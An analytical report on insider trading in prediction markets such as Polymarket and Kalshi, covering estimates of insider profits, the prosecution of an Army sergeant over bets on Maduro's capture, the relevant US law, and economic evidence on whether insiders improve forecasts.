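Market makers' profits provide a comparison for the Polymarket totals. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified about 0.1% of accounts as market makers. These market makers had an average profit of $11,830, according to Blockchain.News' *Prediction Markets Driven by 3.5% of Users, Study Finds*. With about 1,700 such accounts, their total profit was roughly $20 million.

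| Group on Polymarket | Period | Number | Total profit | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings flagged by Mitts and Ofir | February 2024 to February 2026 | 210,718 | $143 million | $680 |
| Suspected insiders (Gómez-Cram and colleagues) | 2023 to 2025 | 1,950 | $29 million | $15,013 |
| Market makers (Gómez-Cram and colleagues) | 2023 to 2025 | about 1,700 | about $20 million | $11,830 |
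| Military Orcas (Anti-Corruption Data Collective) | up to 5 May 2026 | 152 | over $8 million | about $53,000 |

The suspected insiders appear to have made more than the market makers, both in total and on average. The comparison is biased in their favor, because traders had to make at least $1,000 to be counted as suspects, while market makers were counted even if they lost money. Half of the suspects made less than $2,758.

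Skilled accounts almost certainly made more in total than the suspected insiders. Nechepurenko reports that skilled accounts and market makers together took over 30% of all winnings, and that accounts classified as lucky took about 69%. The lucky group includes insiders who had only one secret to trade on.

The dollar value of these percentages depends on the combined profit of all winning accounts. If that profit was 5% of the $13.76 billion traded, or about $690 million, suspected insiders took about 4% of it, and the 54,477 skilled accounts would have made about $190 million, or $3,400 each. If the combined profit was 20% of trading, suspected insiders took about 1%, and the average skilled account made about as much as the average suspect. The 5% and 20% are guesses, but they suggest that people who open an account to trade on one secret take a small share of Polymarket's profits. Counting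 insiders who use older accounts would raise that share, and excluding innocent suspects would lower it.

Comparisons with trading volume are less reliable. The $143 million is about 1% of the $13.76 billion in Gómez-Cram and colleagues' data, but only 0.26% of the $54.4 billion that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted over a longer period. The longer period doesn't fully explain the gap. The collective counted $5.1 billion of sports bets in the last quarter of 2025 alone, while the shares Nechepurenko reports imply about $4.9 billion of sports bets for all three years from 2023. The two groups must have measured volume differently, perhaps because one counted the $1 face value of each contract and the other the price paid. Sethi writes in *Guessing Games* that wash trading, where people trade with themselves to make the market look active, was significant on Polymarket in some periods.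 This inflates volume and makes insiders' share of it look smaller.

Insiders probably matter much more in military markets than on Polymarket as a whole. By mid-March 2026, bettors had spent $9.3 million on winning longshots in military markets, at 35 cents or less. Those bets made a profit of at least $17 million if the buyers held them until the end. Even if every Orca was an insider and their $8 million came entirely from longshots, they would account for at most a little under half of that profit.

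Some of the remaining profit may also have depended on inside information. The collective found that high-volume traders and bots, which made most of the overall profits, tended to buy after the Orcas in markets on major military events. Someone who copies an insider's trade from the public ledger is a skilled outsider, since anyone can read the ledger, but their edge still comes from the insider's information.

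## What do the known insider cases show?

Statistical screens can identify accounts that won suspiciously often, but they can't show what the owners knew. Court cases offer better evidence because investigators can connect an account to a person and that person's job. The best-documented case involves Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the capture of Nicolás Maduro. In most other cases, the public knows little beyond the size of the profit and the date.

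### The Maduro bets, trade by trade

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Van Dyke on 23 April 2026, the day prosecutors unsealed his indictment. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes what he allegedly bought and when.

Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the Army's Special Forces, signed a nondisclosure agreement on 8 December 2025. Three days later Polymarket listed a contract that would pay $1 if Maduro lost power, for any length of time, by 31 January. On 26 December Van Dyke opened a Polymarket account and moved about $35,000 from his bank to a cryptocurrency exchange account that he hadn't used all year. He then bought in stages.

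| When he bought | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Evening of 30 December | about 14,600 |
| Evening of 1 January | 73,700 |
| Morning of 2 January | about 90,300 |
| 8:30 to 10 p.m. on 2 January | more than 250,000 |

He paid about $32,538 for more than 436,000 contracts, an average of 7.4 cents each. President Trump announced the capture at 4:21 the next morning, and within four minutes the price rose from 37.5 cents to 95.5 cents. Van Dyke made more than $404,000 on these contracts, about 12 times what he had paid.

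Because he bought at 7.4 cents, his expected profit would have been about $186,000 even if the raid had had only a 50% chance of removing Maduro by the deadline.

His buying hardly moved the price, even though he bought more than half of his contracts in 90 minutes on the evening of 2 January. The price stayed below 13 cents from 29 December until 1:15 a.m. on 3 January, apart from a brief jump to about 22 cents at 10:42 p.m. that evening. It rose to 37.5 cents in the three hours before Trump's announcement. The CFTC doesn't identify the buyers during those hours, who may have been other insiders or people who had noticed the raid in Caracas.

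Van Dyke also made just over $5,000 on three related contracts. One asked whether the US would invade Venezuela by 31 January, and it settled "no", although American forces had entered the country and seized its president. Van Dyke had helped to plan the raid, but he profited on this contract only because he sold his "yes" position on 3 January. He would have lost his stake if he had held it until the market settled.

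The Justice Department puts his total stake at $33,034 and his profit at $409,881, over about 13 bets. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the stake as $33,934, and the difference is probably a typo. Mitts and Ofir give a stake of $38,500 and a profit of roughly $485,000. The official figures are probably more reliable, since investigators also traced his bank and exchange accounts.

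Reports of unusual trading appeared in the press and on social media soon after the raid. Prosecutors allege that on 6 January Van Dyke asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email. He also changed the email address on his exchange account to one that wasn't in his name. These steps could hide little, because the money had come from his own bank account. On 15 January he moved $444,209 from the exchange back to a personal bank account, according to the CFTC.

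Mitts and Ofir argue that insiders have an incentive to use Polymarket instead of Kalshi because Polymarket's legal status is less settled. Van Dyke's behaviour doesn't fit this well. He used a virtual private network to reach Polymarket, but on 24 December he had applied for an account at a regulated American exchange that also offered contracts on Maduro's removal. He contacted its customer support on three consecutive days but never managed to open the account.

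Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. He faces three commodities charges and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and a wire fraud charge carrying up to 20. His lawyer Mark Geragos says the bets broke no laws (Fisher, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*, 2026). A week before the trial, Teny Geragos, another of his lawyers, argued that prosecutors had no evidence connecting the alleged crimes to New York (ABC News, *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*, 2026). Jury selection took place on 7 December 2026, and opening statements were due the next day.

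### Soldiers, engineers and a pop star's friends

There is much less evidence about the Iran strike of 28 February 2026. Mitts and Ofir report that six newly created wallets together made about $1.2 million on shares bought for as little as 10 cents. If every share had cost 10 cents, the total stake would have been about $133,000, or $22,000 per wallet, but it was probably higher because 10 cents was the lowest price.

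Mitts and Ofir describe Magamyman's bets alongside these six wallets. But if NDTV was right about Magamyman's long record of bets on Iran, that account wasn't new. The six new wallets could all belong to one person. Mitts and Ofir don't identify the owner of any of the accounts. They note that the traders may have been foreign nationals, which would make them harder to prosecute in the US.

Israeli prosecutors indicted a civilian and a military reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to profit on Polymarket. A civilian would normally have to get such information from somebody else, so one secret may reach several traders, as it did in the stock-tipping networks that Ahern traced.

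In May 2026, American prosecutors brought a case against a Google information security engineer, accusing him of fraudulently making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). He didn't enter a plea at his first court appearance. The bets in this case are apparently the ones Mitts and Ofir describe on "Year in Search", Google's annual list of popular searches.

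If the accusation is true, the engineer's bet was safer than the soldier's, because the ranking was already finished, while the soldier bet on an event that could still have been called off. The reality show *Survivor* creates a similar opportunity because it airs months after filming. ABC News reported that Kalshi's customers predicted the winner of a recent season with remarkable accuracy, and that this led to speculation that people involved in the show had bet on the result or leaked it.

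Mitts and Ofir also mention a trader who seemed to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's web browser. A launch date is less certain than a finished ranking, since a company can postpone a product at the last moment. Many engineers, marketing staff and outside partners may also know the date, which makes a leak harder to trace.

Another trader, called romanticpaul, bought heavily in the days before Taylor Swift announced her engagement to Travis Kelce. The trader could have been a friend of the couple or a fan who was good at reading public clues.

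George Santos, a former congressman, had a different kind of advantage because he could affect the result. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*, another law firm's summary, describes a CFTC order about his trades in a contract on the State of the Union address. The CFTC found that he made misleading public statements about his travel plans to push the price towards whichever side he held. Those statements could make the price less accurate, whereas an insider's purchases usually make it more accurate.

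| Case | What the trader may have known | Known figures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro raid | Military plan | Average price 7.4 cents on the main contract; total stake $33,034; profit $409,881 | Charged, on trial |
| Iran strike, six new wallets | Military plan | Prices from 10 cents; joint profit about $1.2 million | Suspected |
| Iran strike, Magamyman | Military plan | Price about 17 cents; stake $87,000; profit about $431,000 on the strike | Suspected |
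| Israeli civilian and reservist | Classified wartime information | – | Charged |
| Google engineer | Search rankings | Profit over $1 million | Charged |
| OpenAI's browser | Product launch | – | Suspected |
| Taylor Swift's engagement | Private plans | – | Suspected |
| George Santos | His own travel plans | – | CFTC finding of manipulation |

Only the Santos case has produced an official finding, and it concerns manipulation, not the theft of a secret.

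### Small stakes and narrow questions

Where the figures are known, traders made very large returns on modest stakes. The median trader in Ahern's stock-market cases invested $200,000 per tip. Van Dyke allegedly invested about a sixth as much and made almost six times the profit.

The low price explains most of that difference. A share price can double on good news, but a 7.4-cent contract pays more than 13 times its cost if the event happens. The contracts were cheap because the public had little idea that the event was close, and because it had to happen by a deadline, which adds little risk for someone who knows the date.

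New accounts are also easy to explain, because soldiers and engineers who come across a valuable secret may never have used a prediction market before. But as with the military Orcas, a new account could belong to a newcomer with no secret.

### Insiders who escape notice

These cases are a poor guide to the typical insider because people look for insiders by searching for these features. On Polymarket, anyone can search the ledger for a new account that has won a large sum on a longshot. If Van Dyke had spent the same $33,034 on winning contracts at 60 cents, he would have made about $22,000 and probably attracted no attention.

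Insiders who lose are even harder to detect. If the raid had slipped to February, the market would probably have settled "no", and a soldier with secret information would have looked like any other gambler who had lost $33,000 on a longshot.

Kalshi searches differently because it knows its customers' names. Its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told ABC News that his team checks social media and employment records for connections between a bettor and an event. For election markets, it compares customers' names with federal lists of salaried campaign staff, who aren't allowed to trade in those markets. This comparison should work well for campaign staff but less well for their relatives, who usually aren't on the lists.

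Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and said it had passed that number in the first three months of 2026. The increase could reflect more trading, closer checking or more insiders, and an investigation doesn't mean anyone broke the rules. Still, investigations far outnumber public cases.

Some traders have paid fines. Mitts and Ofir write that the CFTC fined a political candidate and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. However, DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026) calls the Van Dyke complaint the agency's first insider-trading charge over event contracts, so the fines probably came from Kalshi's own disciplinary process.

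Prosecutors add a further bias because they choose cases they can prove. A case is easier to prove if the suspect used a bank account in his own name and had signed a promise to keep the secret. A friend of Taylor Swift who trades on inside information has probably signed no such promise and may not have broken any law.

### When betting on a secret is illegal

American law doesn't ban all trading on nonpublic information. Securities law bans it in two main situations. Company insiders may not use secret information to trade with shareholders they owe a duty to. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a trader also commits fraud by secretly using information in breach of a duty to its source. Both rules apply only to securities, such as shares, and Mitts and Ofir think most contracts on wars or economic events are unlikely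 to qualify.

Prosecutors have turned to commodities law instead. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and deceit in connection with commodity sales, futures and swaps (a broad class of financial contracts). It is modelled on the main anti-fraud rule for securities, but it doesn't generally require traders to disclose what they know. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on a secret generally becomes illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

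A shipping company that has seen danger in a strait could probably buy contracts on the strait's closure legally, but a clerk who had promised to keep the company's reports confidential probably couldn't. The clerk would be defrauding the company, although the people who sold the contracts would lose the money. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* (2026) identifies this misappropriation theory as the basis of the case against Van Dyke.

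The law gives government secrets extra protection. One section of the Commodity Exchange Act prohibits federal employees from trading swaps for personal gain on nonpublic information from their jobs. Another prohibits anyone from trading swaps on information misappropriated from the government. Lawyers call it the "Eddie Murphy rule" after the film *Trading Places*, in which two brokers try to profit from a stolen crop report. Neither the Justice Department nor the CFTC had used the rule to charge insider trading before Van Dyke's case, according to Skadden.

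The CFTC cites a screenshot Van Dyke saved in November 2025 as evidence that he knew his information was secret. The screenshot showed an AI system's answer that the Special Forces have many classified files the public can't see.

The harder question is whether his contracts were swaps. The legal definition covers contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The CFTC argues that Maduro's removal could affect oil prices, Venezuelan government bonds and the country's currency. This seems reasonable, but almost any event has some economic consequence, so the definition needs a limit.

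Federal appeals courts disagree about how far the CFTC's authority over prediction markets extends. Prosecutors say the Maduro contracts are "inherently economic" and count as swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, one of the less favourable courts (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). In November a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts offered by the company Novig were not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). That decision doesn't bind the judge in Van Dyke's case, and the fall of an oil-producing country's president has clearer economic effects than the result of a sports game.

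The wire fraud charge doesn't depend on the definition of a swap, but it has a different weakness, because the statute requires the misappropriation of "money or property", as Akin Gump (2026) points out. Mitts and Ofir add that the information must have had commercial value to whoever held it, and cite *United States v. Chastain* (2025), a case about insider trading in digital collectibles. Plans for a raid are valuable to a bettor, but the Army wasn't going to sell them, so they may not meet that requirement. Van Dyke's nondisclosure agreement described such information as the government's property, which may help the prosecution but doesn't necessarily satisfy the statute.

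### New rules, and the people they miss

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule on contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and illegal acts. Fisher describes it as a prohibition, but the passage quoted in the same article also includes the question of whether a contract is contrary to the public interest. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) likewise describes a method for judging such contracts, so the rule is probably not an automatic ban. It takes effect 60 days after publication.

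Another new CFTC rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with reporting requirements starting on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to follow one person's trades across regulated exchanges, but it may not help much with tracking trades on Polymarket's offshore exchange.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Polymarket in September, calling it an "illegal, unlicensed gambling operation". If prediction-market contracts are gambling and not swaps, states would have more power over the exchanges, but the federal provisions used against Van Dyke would be harder to apply.

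Levin and colleagues note that some exchanges prohibit conduct that federal authorities might be unable to punish. An exchange can ban campaign staff from election markets without proving that any of them stole a secret. It can punish violations with account suspensions or fines, but not prison.

Representative Ritchie Torres introduced the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act of 2026. As Mitts and Ofir describe the bill, it would bar federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on contracts about which they have important nonpublic information. By that description, it would not cover an Army sergeant, a Google engineer or a friend of Taylor Swift.

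## Do insiders make the market's forecasts better, and who pays?

Robin Hanson, the economist who designed the automated market maker described earlier, wants insiders to trade. "You want the most accurate prices," he says in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026), an interview published three days after prosecutors unsealed the charges against Van Dyke. Hanson thinks that prediction markets exist to inform decisions, and that people who already know the outcome can inform them best.

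Two law professors, Macey and Enriques (2026), develop the argument in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* by comparing prediction markets with stock markets. A stock market raises money for companies and holds people's savings, so it is useful even when its prices are imprecise. A prediction market does neither. Its contracts are side bets, and all it gives the public is a price that anyone can read for free, so an insider who pushes that price towards the truth makes the market more useful. In 2025 the contract on the eventual winner of the Nobel Peace Prize rose from below 2 cents to above 70 in the hours before the announcement. Macey and Enriques think the market worked as it should, and that any leak was for the Norwegian institution to deal with.

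The argument that insiders improve forecasts depends on their trades moving the price, which they have a strong reason to avoid. Van Dyke's alleged purchases hardly moved the price of the Maduro contract, so the public got almost no warning in return for the money other traders lost to him.

### When an insider drives out the analysts

Even an insider who moves the price can leave it less accurate. In *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices*, Fishman and Hagerty (1992) modelled a share traded in a single auction like Kyle's. Analysts can pay to research the share's value, while an insider gets a better estimate for free. Analysts expect smaller profits when they have to compete with an insider, so some of them stop doing research. The price becomes more accurate only if the insider adds more information than is lost when those analysts leave.

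In the model, a trader adds *h*/(2 + *h*) to the accuracy of the price, where *h* is the precision of the trader's estimate (one divided by the variance of its error) relative to that of public information. An analyst with an *h* of 1 adds one-third. An insider with an *h* of 4 has an estimate four times as precise but adds two-thirds, only twice as much, because better-informed traders hold back more of what they know to avoid moving the price against themselves.

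The table applies the model to a widely followed share and an obscure one, assuming in each case that the analysts only just cover their costs before the insider arrives.

| Share | Traders without an insider | Traders with an insider | Uncertainty left without an insider | Uncertainty left with an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely followed | 10 analysts | 7 analysts and the insider | 23% | 25% |
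| Obscure | 1 analyst | the insider alone | 75% | 60% |

In the widely followed share, the insider drives out three analysts and the price becomes slightly less accurate, even though the remaining traders together know more than the original ten did. In the obscure share, the insider replaces one analyst who knew much less, and the price becomes more accurate. Fishman and Hagerty suggest that insider trading may therefore make share prices less accurate for large companies and more accurate for small ones.

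The result depends on the assumptions. If research costs some analysts much less than others, fewer of them quit, and the insider may make the price of a popular share more accurate too. The result also assumes a single auction. If trading continues all day, Kyle's insider eventually reveals everything he knows. Finally, analysts give up only if they expect an insider. That seems unlikely in most prediction markets, but someone considering months of tracking aircraft to bet on air strikes has good reason to worry that soldiers will bet on what they know.

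### Betfair charges its best customers

In June 2011, Betfair began charging about 0.1% of its customers up to 60% of their future profits. Brown (2014), in *The Distribution of Information in Speculative Markets*, used this change to study how well a market forecasts without some of its best forecasters.

The charge applied to people who had made more than £250,000, bet in more than 1,000 markets and paid less than 40% of their profits in commission. It gave them a strong reason to leave Betfair. Brown gives an extreme example in which a winning £1 bet could earn as little as 45p on Betfair, compared with £1.07 on its main rival, Betdaq.

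Brown measured how well the odds at the start of a race predicted the winner, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Across 11,307 British and Irish races, Betfair's score fell from 0.145 before the charge to 0.138 after it. That is a fall of 0.7 percentage points, or about 5% of the original score, though people often describe it as a fall of 0.7%.

The races themselves might have become harder to predict, since the weather and the mix of races change during the year. To allow for this, Brown used bookmakers' odds on the same races as a control, since the charge didn't apply to bookmakers' customers. The bookmakers' score fell from 0.133 to 0.128. The charge can explain only the small remaining difference, which is not statistically significant. Another measure of accuracy and a later set of 5,340 races gave much the same result.

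This would mean little if the experts had stayed on Betfair and paid. Brown cites the odds as evidence that some left. Makers who are less afraid of informed customers can offer better odds, and average odds on Betfair rose from 49/1 to 55/1, while bookmakers' odds hardly changed. But the median on Betfair was 14/1 in both periods, so the rise came mostly from extreme longshots. A move from 49/1 to 55/1 lowers a horse's implied chance only from 2.0% to 1.8%. Some experts probably left, but we can't tell how many from the odds.

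Another weakness is that the bookmakers in the control group can watch Betfair's prices, so their odds may also have become less accurate if Betfair lost information. Traders could also have carried information back to Betfair by exploiting gaps between its prices and Betdaq's. The estimates are noisy, too. The 95% confidence interval for Betfair's average score was about ten times as wide as the effect Brown was trying to detect, although comparing the same races in both markets removes some of that noise.

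The charge also missed most insiders. To spare lucky customers, Betfair ignored any market that had supplied more than half of someone's profit. A stable lad with a few good tips a year would never have had to pay it. Brown's experiment therefore tests what happens when a market loses highly successful regulars, many of them probably skilled outsiders, and provides little evidence about what happens when it loses insiders.

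Some of the detailed results fit Fishman and Hagerty's model. At weekends, when more ordinary people can bet, Betfair's score rose by 0.4 points while the bookmakers' fell by 0.5. Other bettors may have done more research once the experts were gone. But none of these differences between types of race is statistically significant, so they may well be due to chance.

### Why 0.1% may not matter when 3% does

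The Betfair result seems to conflict with Gómez-Cram and colleagues' finding that about 3% of Polymarket accounts do most of the price discovery. Macey and Enriques report that these accounts trade in 78 markets on average, and that the crowd supplies about 70% of the volume but almost no information.

Both findings can be true. If Polymarket drove away the most successful 0.1% of its accounts, about 97% of the skilled ones would remain. The remaining skilled traders would have more mistakes to profit from, and so more reason to look for them. Skilled traders' orders predict outcomes, which shows who corrects prices now, but not how inaccurate prices would be if some of those traders left.

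Experts are also easier to replace in racing, because thousands of people can watch the same videos and see the same horses in the parade ring. If only a few dozen people know about a planned raid, others can't reliably replace that knowledge with research, however much they do.

Insiders seem to account for little of Polymarket's overall accuracy. Macey and Enriques report that a June 2026 version of Gómez-Cram and colleagues' study flagged 967 likely insiders, using different criteria from those behind the earlier figure of 1,950. These 967 accounted for 0.2% of trading and appeared in only 6% of markets. The much larger set of trades flagged by Mitts and Ofir also contained little information on average. The prices paid implied a 74.4% chance of winning, and 75.0% won, although the most suspicious trades did considerably better. A perfectly enforced ban on insiders would probably leave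 most of Polymarket's forecasts almost unchanged and make a few much worse.

### Good forecasts without obvious insiders

Markets can also forecast well when hardly anyone has inside information. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, compares Kalshi's forecasts of economic data with surveys and with forecasts derived from other financial markets. Kalshi's forecasts were at least as accurate, according to Central Banking's *Fed paper touts prediction market data for monetary policy*, and may be more accurate for important figures, according to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026).

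A few government statisticians see the inflation rate before its release, and central bankers know how they intend to vote, so these markets could have insiders. But there is no obvious sign that Kalshi needed them to make accurate forecasts.

Older examples give clearer evidence that markets can forecast well without inside information. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) cites research showing that the price of orange juice futures improved on the US National Weather Service's forecasts, and nobody has inside information about a frost. In 1988 the University of Iowa's election market had fewer than 200 traders, and its forecast came within 0.2 percentage points of the popular vote, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026). No trader could have known how tens of millions of people would vote, though one accurate election forecast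 could be luck.

### An hour's warning

Suppose a contract trades at 17 cents for 30 days and then pays $1. If an insider pushes the price to 90 cents an hour before the news, the average squared error of the forecast over the month falls by about 0.1%. If the insider does so ten days before the news, the error falls by a third.

The timing matters even more to someone who has to act on the forecast. With an hour's notice of an air strike, an airline might turn a plane around, but a shipping company may need days to send a tanker by another route. Knowing who won the Nobel Peace Prize a few hours early helps almost nobody, except perhaps a newspaper preparing a profile.

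Insiders and skilled outsiders can profit from a forecast whether or not anyone needs it. Roytburg describes an anonymous trader who made about $300,000 by correctly predicting four of President Biden's pardons in the last hours of his administration. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, a 21-year-old flew to San Francisco, timed rehearsals of the national anthem from outside the stadium and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on its length. CLS Blue Sky Blog defends him because he worked for his information and broke no promise to get it. That is a good reason to let him keep the money, but it doesn't make an accurate forecast of the anthem's length useful.

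Insiders also have reasons to delay, and Van Dyke allegedly did much of his buying in the last few hours. Hanson's 2007 paper, mainly about company shares, discusses a rule that would make well-informed traders announce each trade in advance, perhaps by an hour. Market makers could then change their offers before the trade, and everyone would see the information sooner. But the rule would also take away much of the insider's profit, and a soldier betting on a classified raid would be very unlikely to follow it.

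### Secrets in a public price

If Van Dyke's purchases had pushed the price to 90 cents, the market's forecast would have been very accurate, and Maduro's guards could have seen it. When the inside information is a military secret, the same price movement produces both the benefit Hanson describes and the harm the army fears.

Hanson accepts that organisations should be able to use contracts to protect their secrets, but he doesn't think everyone else should have to help. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Treat Info Institutions Alike*, he argues that anyone who would ban officials from trading because they might reveal secrets should also ban them from talking to reporters.

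One reader of Overcoming Bias replied that a leak to a journalist informs the whole public and usually harms the source, whereas a bettor profits whether or not the public benefits. This seems right about incentives, though another reader pointed out that officials often leak to help their own careers. An insider also makes the most money if nobody learns the secret until the buying is finished, while a source wants people to learn it.

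Macey and Enriques would treat the soldier's bet as a breach of trust, just as if he had told a relative about the raid, and would leave his employer and the criminal law to punish it. They would also bar exchanges from listing contracts that severely tempt people to reveal secrets. This ban is a substantial exception to their case for informed trading, because it covers some of the events on which insiders could improve the price most.

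### The people on the other side

Other traders pay for insiders' profits, either directly or through wider spreads. Macey and Enriques don't consider this a serious harm. In a stock market, wide spreads make it more expensive to save and to raise capital. In a prediction market, they argue, someone who quits because the other traders are too good loses only some entertainment. Hanson compares the market to a poker table, where a player who can't spot the fool should leave.

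Poker players know what kind of game they are in, but a reader of Overcoming Bias objected that typical customers of exchanges don't realise they are betting against people with secrets, and that the exchanges encourage them to think the contest is fair. A clear warning would address part of this objection, but one that worked too well would drive away the people whose losses pay for the research.

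*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* studies a case in which customers left for another reason: a major football tournament that coincides every other year with the Queen's Club tennis tournament in London. In football years between 2008 and 2013, trades on Betfair's tennis markets were 18% less frequent before matches and 15% less frequent during play. The paper reports that forecast errors were 13% higher before matches and 16% higher during play.

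This is only modest evidence that smaller crowds forecast worse. It covers six tournaments and measures error as the gap between the price and the result, which is larger when the players are evenly matched, even if the prices are correct. A correct price of 50 cents always differs from the result by 50 cents, while a correct price of 90 cents differs by 18 cents on average. By another measure in the same study, prices were more closely matched to the players' actual chances of winning in the football years.

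Insiders haven't yet driven makers off Kalshi. If they did, someone else could pay for the forecast. According to a reply on Hanson's blog, people who want information could subsidise a market, as the sponsor of Hanson's market maker does, so that informed traders profit without ordinary customers losing. That would suit a company that needs a sales forecast, but a market on the length of the anthem would probably not find a sponsor.

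### Bettors who control the outcome

Some insiders can cause the event they bet on. French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport's temperature sensor to win weather bets, CLS Blue Sky Blog reports. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged two baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so associates could win bets on them.

Rietz calls this problem "insider control" and considers it more serious than inside information. He told the Tippie College of Business that the market may look accurate in such cases. The insider buys, the price rises, and the insider then makes the event happen, so the fraud would count as a success in a test of forecasting accuracy.

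Macey and Enriques would ban the contracts, on the model of life insurance. The law lets people insure the life of someone whose death would cost them money, but not the life of a stranger, because they would then profit from the stranger's death. By the same reasoning, exchanges shouldn't normally list contracts on the next pitch, a candidate's own withdrawal or the words an executive will use on an earnings call. Banning them would deprive the public of very little useful information.

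They would keep contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rates because twelve people make the decision and businesses could use the contracts to hedge, although they acknowledge that few businesses do so yet. Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, written with the economist Steve Hanke, uses the same contracts as an example of the danger. Koppl argues that if officials can both set rates and bet on them, small traders will spend less effort on the facts and more on guessing what the officials will do.

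That part of the objection seems weak, because anyone forecasting an interest rate already has to guess what the officials will do. A stronger objection is that an official might change a vote to win a bet. The people who sold the contracts would lose their stakes, and borrowers and savers across the country would also have the wrong interest rate.

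## Does the price move before the news, or the news before the price?

An insider's trades can warn the public only if they move the price before the news comes out. Researchers have found some of these early movements on Polymarket. But prices can also move long after the news. In 1998 a company's shares more than quadrupled in a day because of a newspaper article about a discovery that a scientific journal had published five months earlier.

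### A score for leaks

*ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) proposes a measure called the Information Leakage Score. It is the share of a contract's total price movement that came before the news:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

The final value is $1 or $0. Suppose a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the news and then pays $1. The price made 40 cents of its 80-cent rise before the news, so the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the price just before the news was the same as at the opening, and a negative score means it had moved away from the final value.

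A contract can't score above 1, because its price can't pass its final value, but it can score far below zero. One that opens at 90 cents, falls to nothing and then pays out scores −9. Scores near 1 can also be misleading. One contract opened at 94 cents and stood at 99.6 just before the news, so it scored 0.93 for a move of less than six cents. Nechepurenko therefore scores only contracts that open between 10 and 90 cents.

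Even a fairly high score may have nothing to do with insiders. In December 2025, traders bet on whether newly released files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein would name Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister. The contract opened at 17 cents, paid out, and scored 0.57. But 92.6% of the money spent on "yes" before the news came from one wallet that had traded in more than 5,000 markets since 2022. Its owner looks more like a professional trader than someone with one piece of inside information.

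The news came on 18 December, with the release of a batch of photographs that included one of Barak. Two days later the price fell to about 22 cents, and the day after that it was back at 53. This contract's largest price swings came after the news and reflected traders' disagreement over whether a photograph counted as a newly released file under the contract's wording.

### Which moment counts as the news?

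The score depends on the time of the event, which is often hard to establish. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) calculates the score for the contract on US forces entering Iran by 30 April, which paid out because of the F-15E rescue. The contract opened at 25 cents and was at 33.5 cents just before 3 April, the date news reports gave for the raid, which gives a score of +0.11.

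The contract settled six days later. A researcher who doesn't know when the event happened might instead use the price one hour before settlement. By then, doubts about the wording had pushed the price close to zero, which gives a score of −0.33. The first result suggests a small leak, but this one suggests that traders were badly wrong about the same contract.

Smaller changes also affect the score. The paper puts the raid at exactly midnight, probably because only the date was known. Its figures for the preceding 24 hours imply a price of about 47 cents a day earlier, and using that price would raise the score to +0.30.

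*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tried to score every large Polymarket contract on military action, company announcements or official decisions, but few contracts passed the checks.

| Requirement | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| At least $50,000 traded, in one of the three categories | 12,708 |
| Wording that allows a clear classification | 2,375 |
| Not a deadline that passed without the event | 1,151 |
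| A date for the event, with reasonable confidence | 442 |
| Complete price records | 358 |
| Suitable prices and an event after the opening | 88 |
| A similar score when the event's time shifts by up to a day | 12 |

An AI system searched the web for the dates. When Nechepurenko had a different system repeat the search for a sample, the two systems gave the same date in only 26 of 45 cases. They agreed most often about military and corporate events. Legal and regulatory proceedings were harder because a decision may be announced on one date and take effect on another.

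The method also failed to score 31 of the 32 contracts linked to publicly reported suspicions of insider trading, the cases that prompted it. The one it could score, on whether American regulators would approve a Bitcoin fund, scored 0.01. The Iran contract that had scored +0.11 dropped out because the system couldn't date the event with enough confidence.

### Why a price falls while nothing happens

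Most documented cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date. The price of such a contract should fall as time passes without the event happening, even if there is no other news.

Suppose an event has the same chance of happening on each of the next 30 days, and a contract that covers all of them opens at 40 cents. After 20 days without the event, only ten chances remain, so the correct price is

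1 − 0.6^(10/30) ≈ 0.16

If the event then comes as a complete surprise, the score is about −0.4. The fall from 40 cents to 16 counts as a movement in the wrong direction, even though traders made no mistake.

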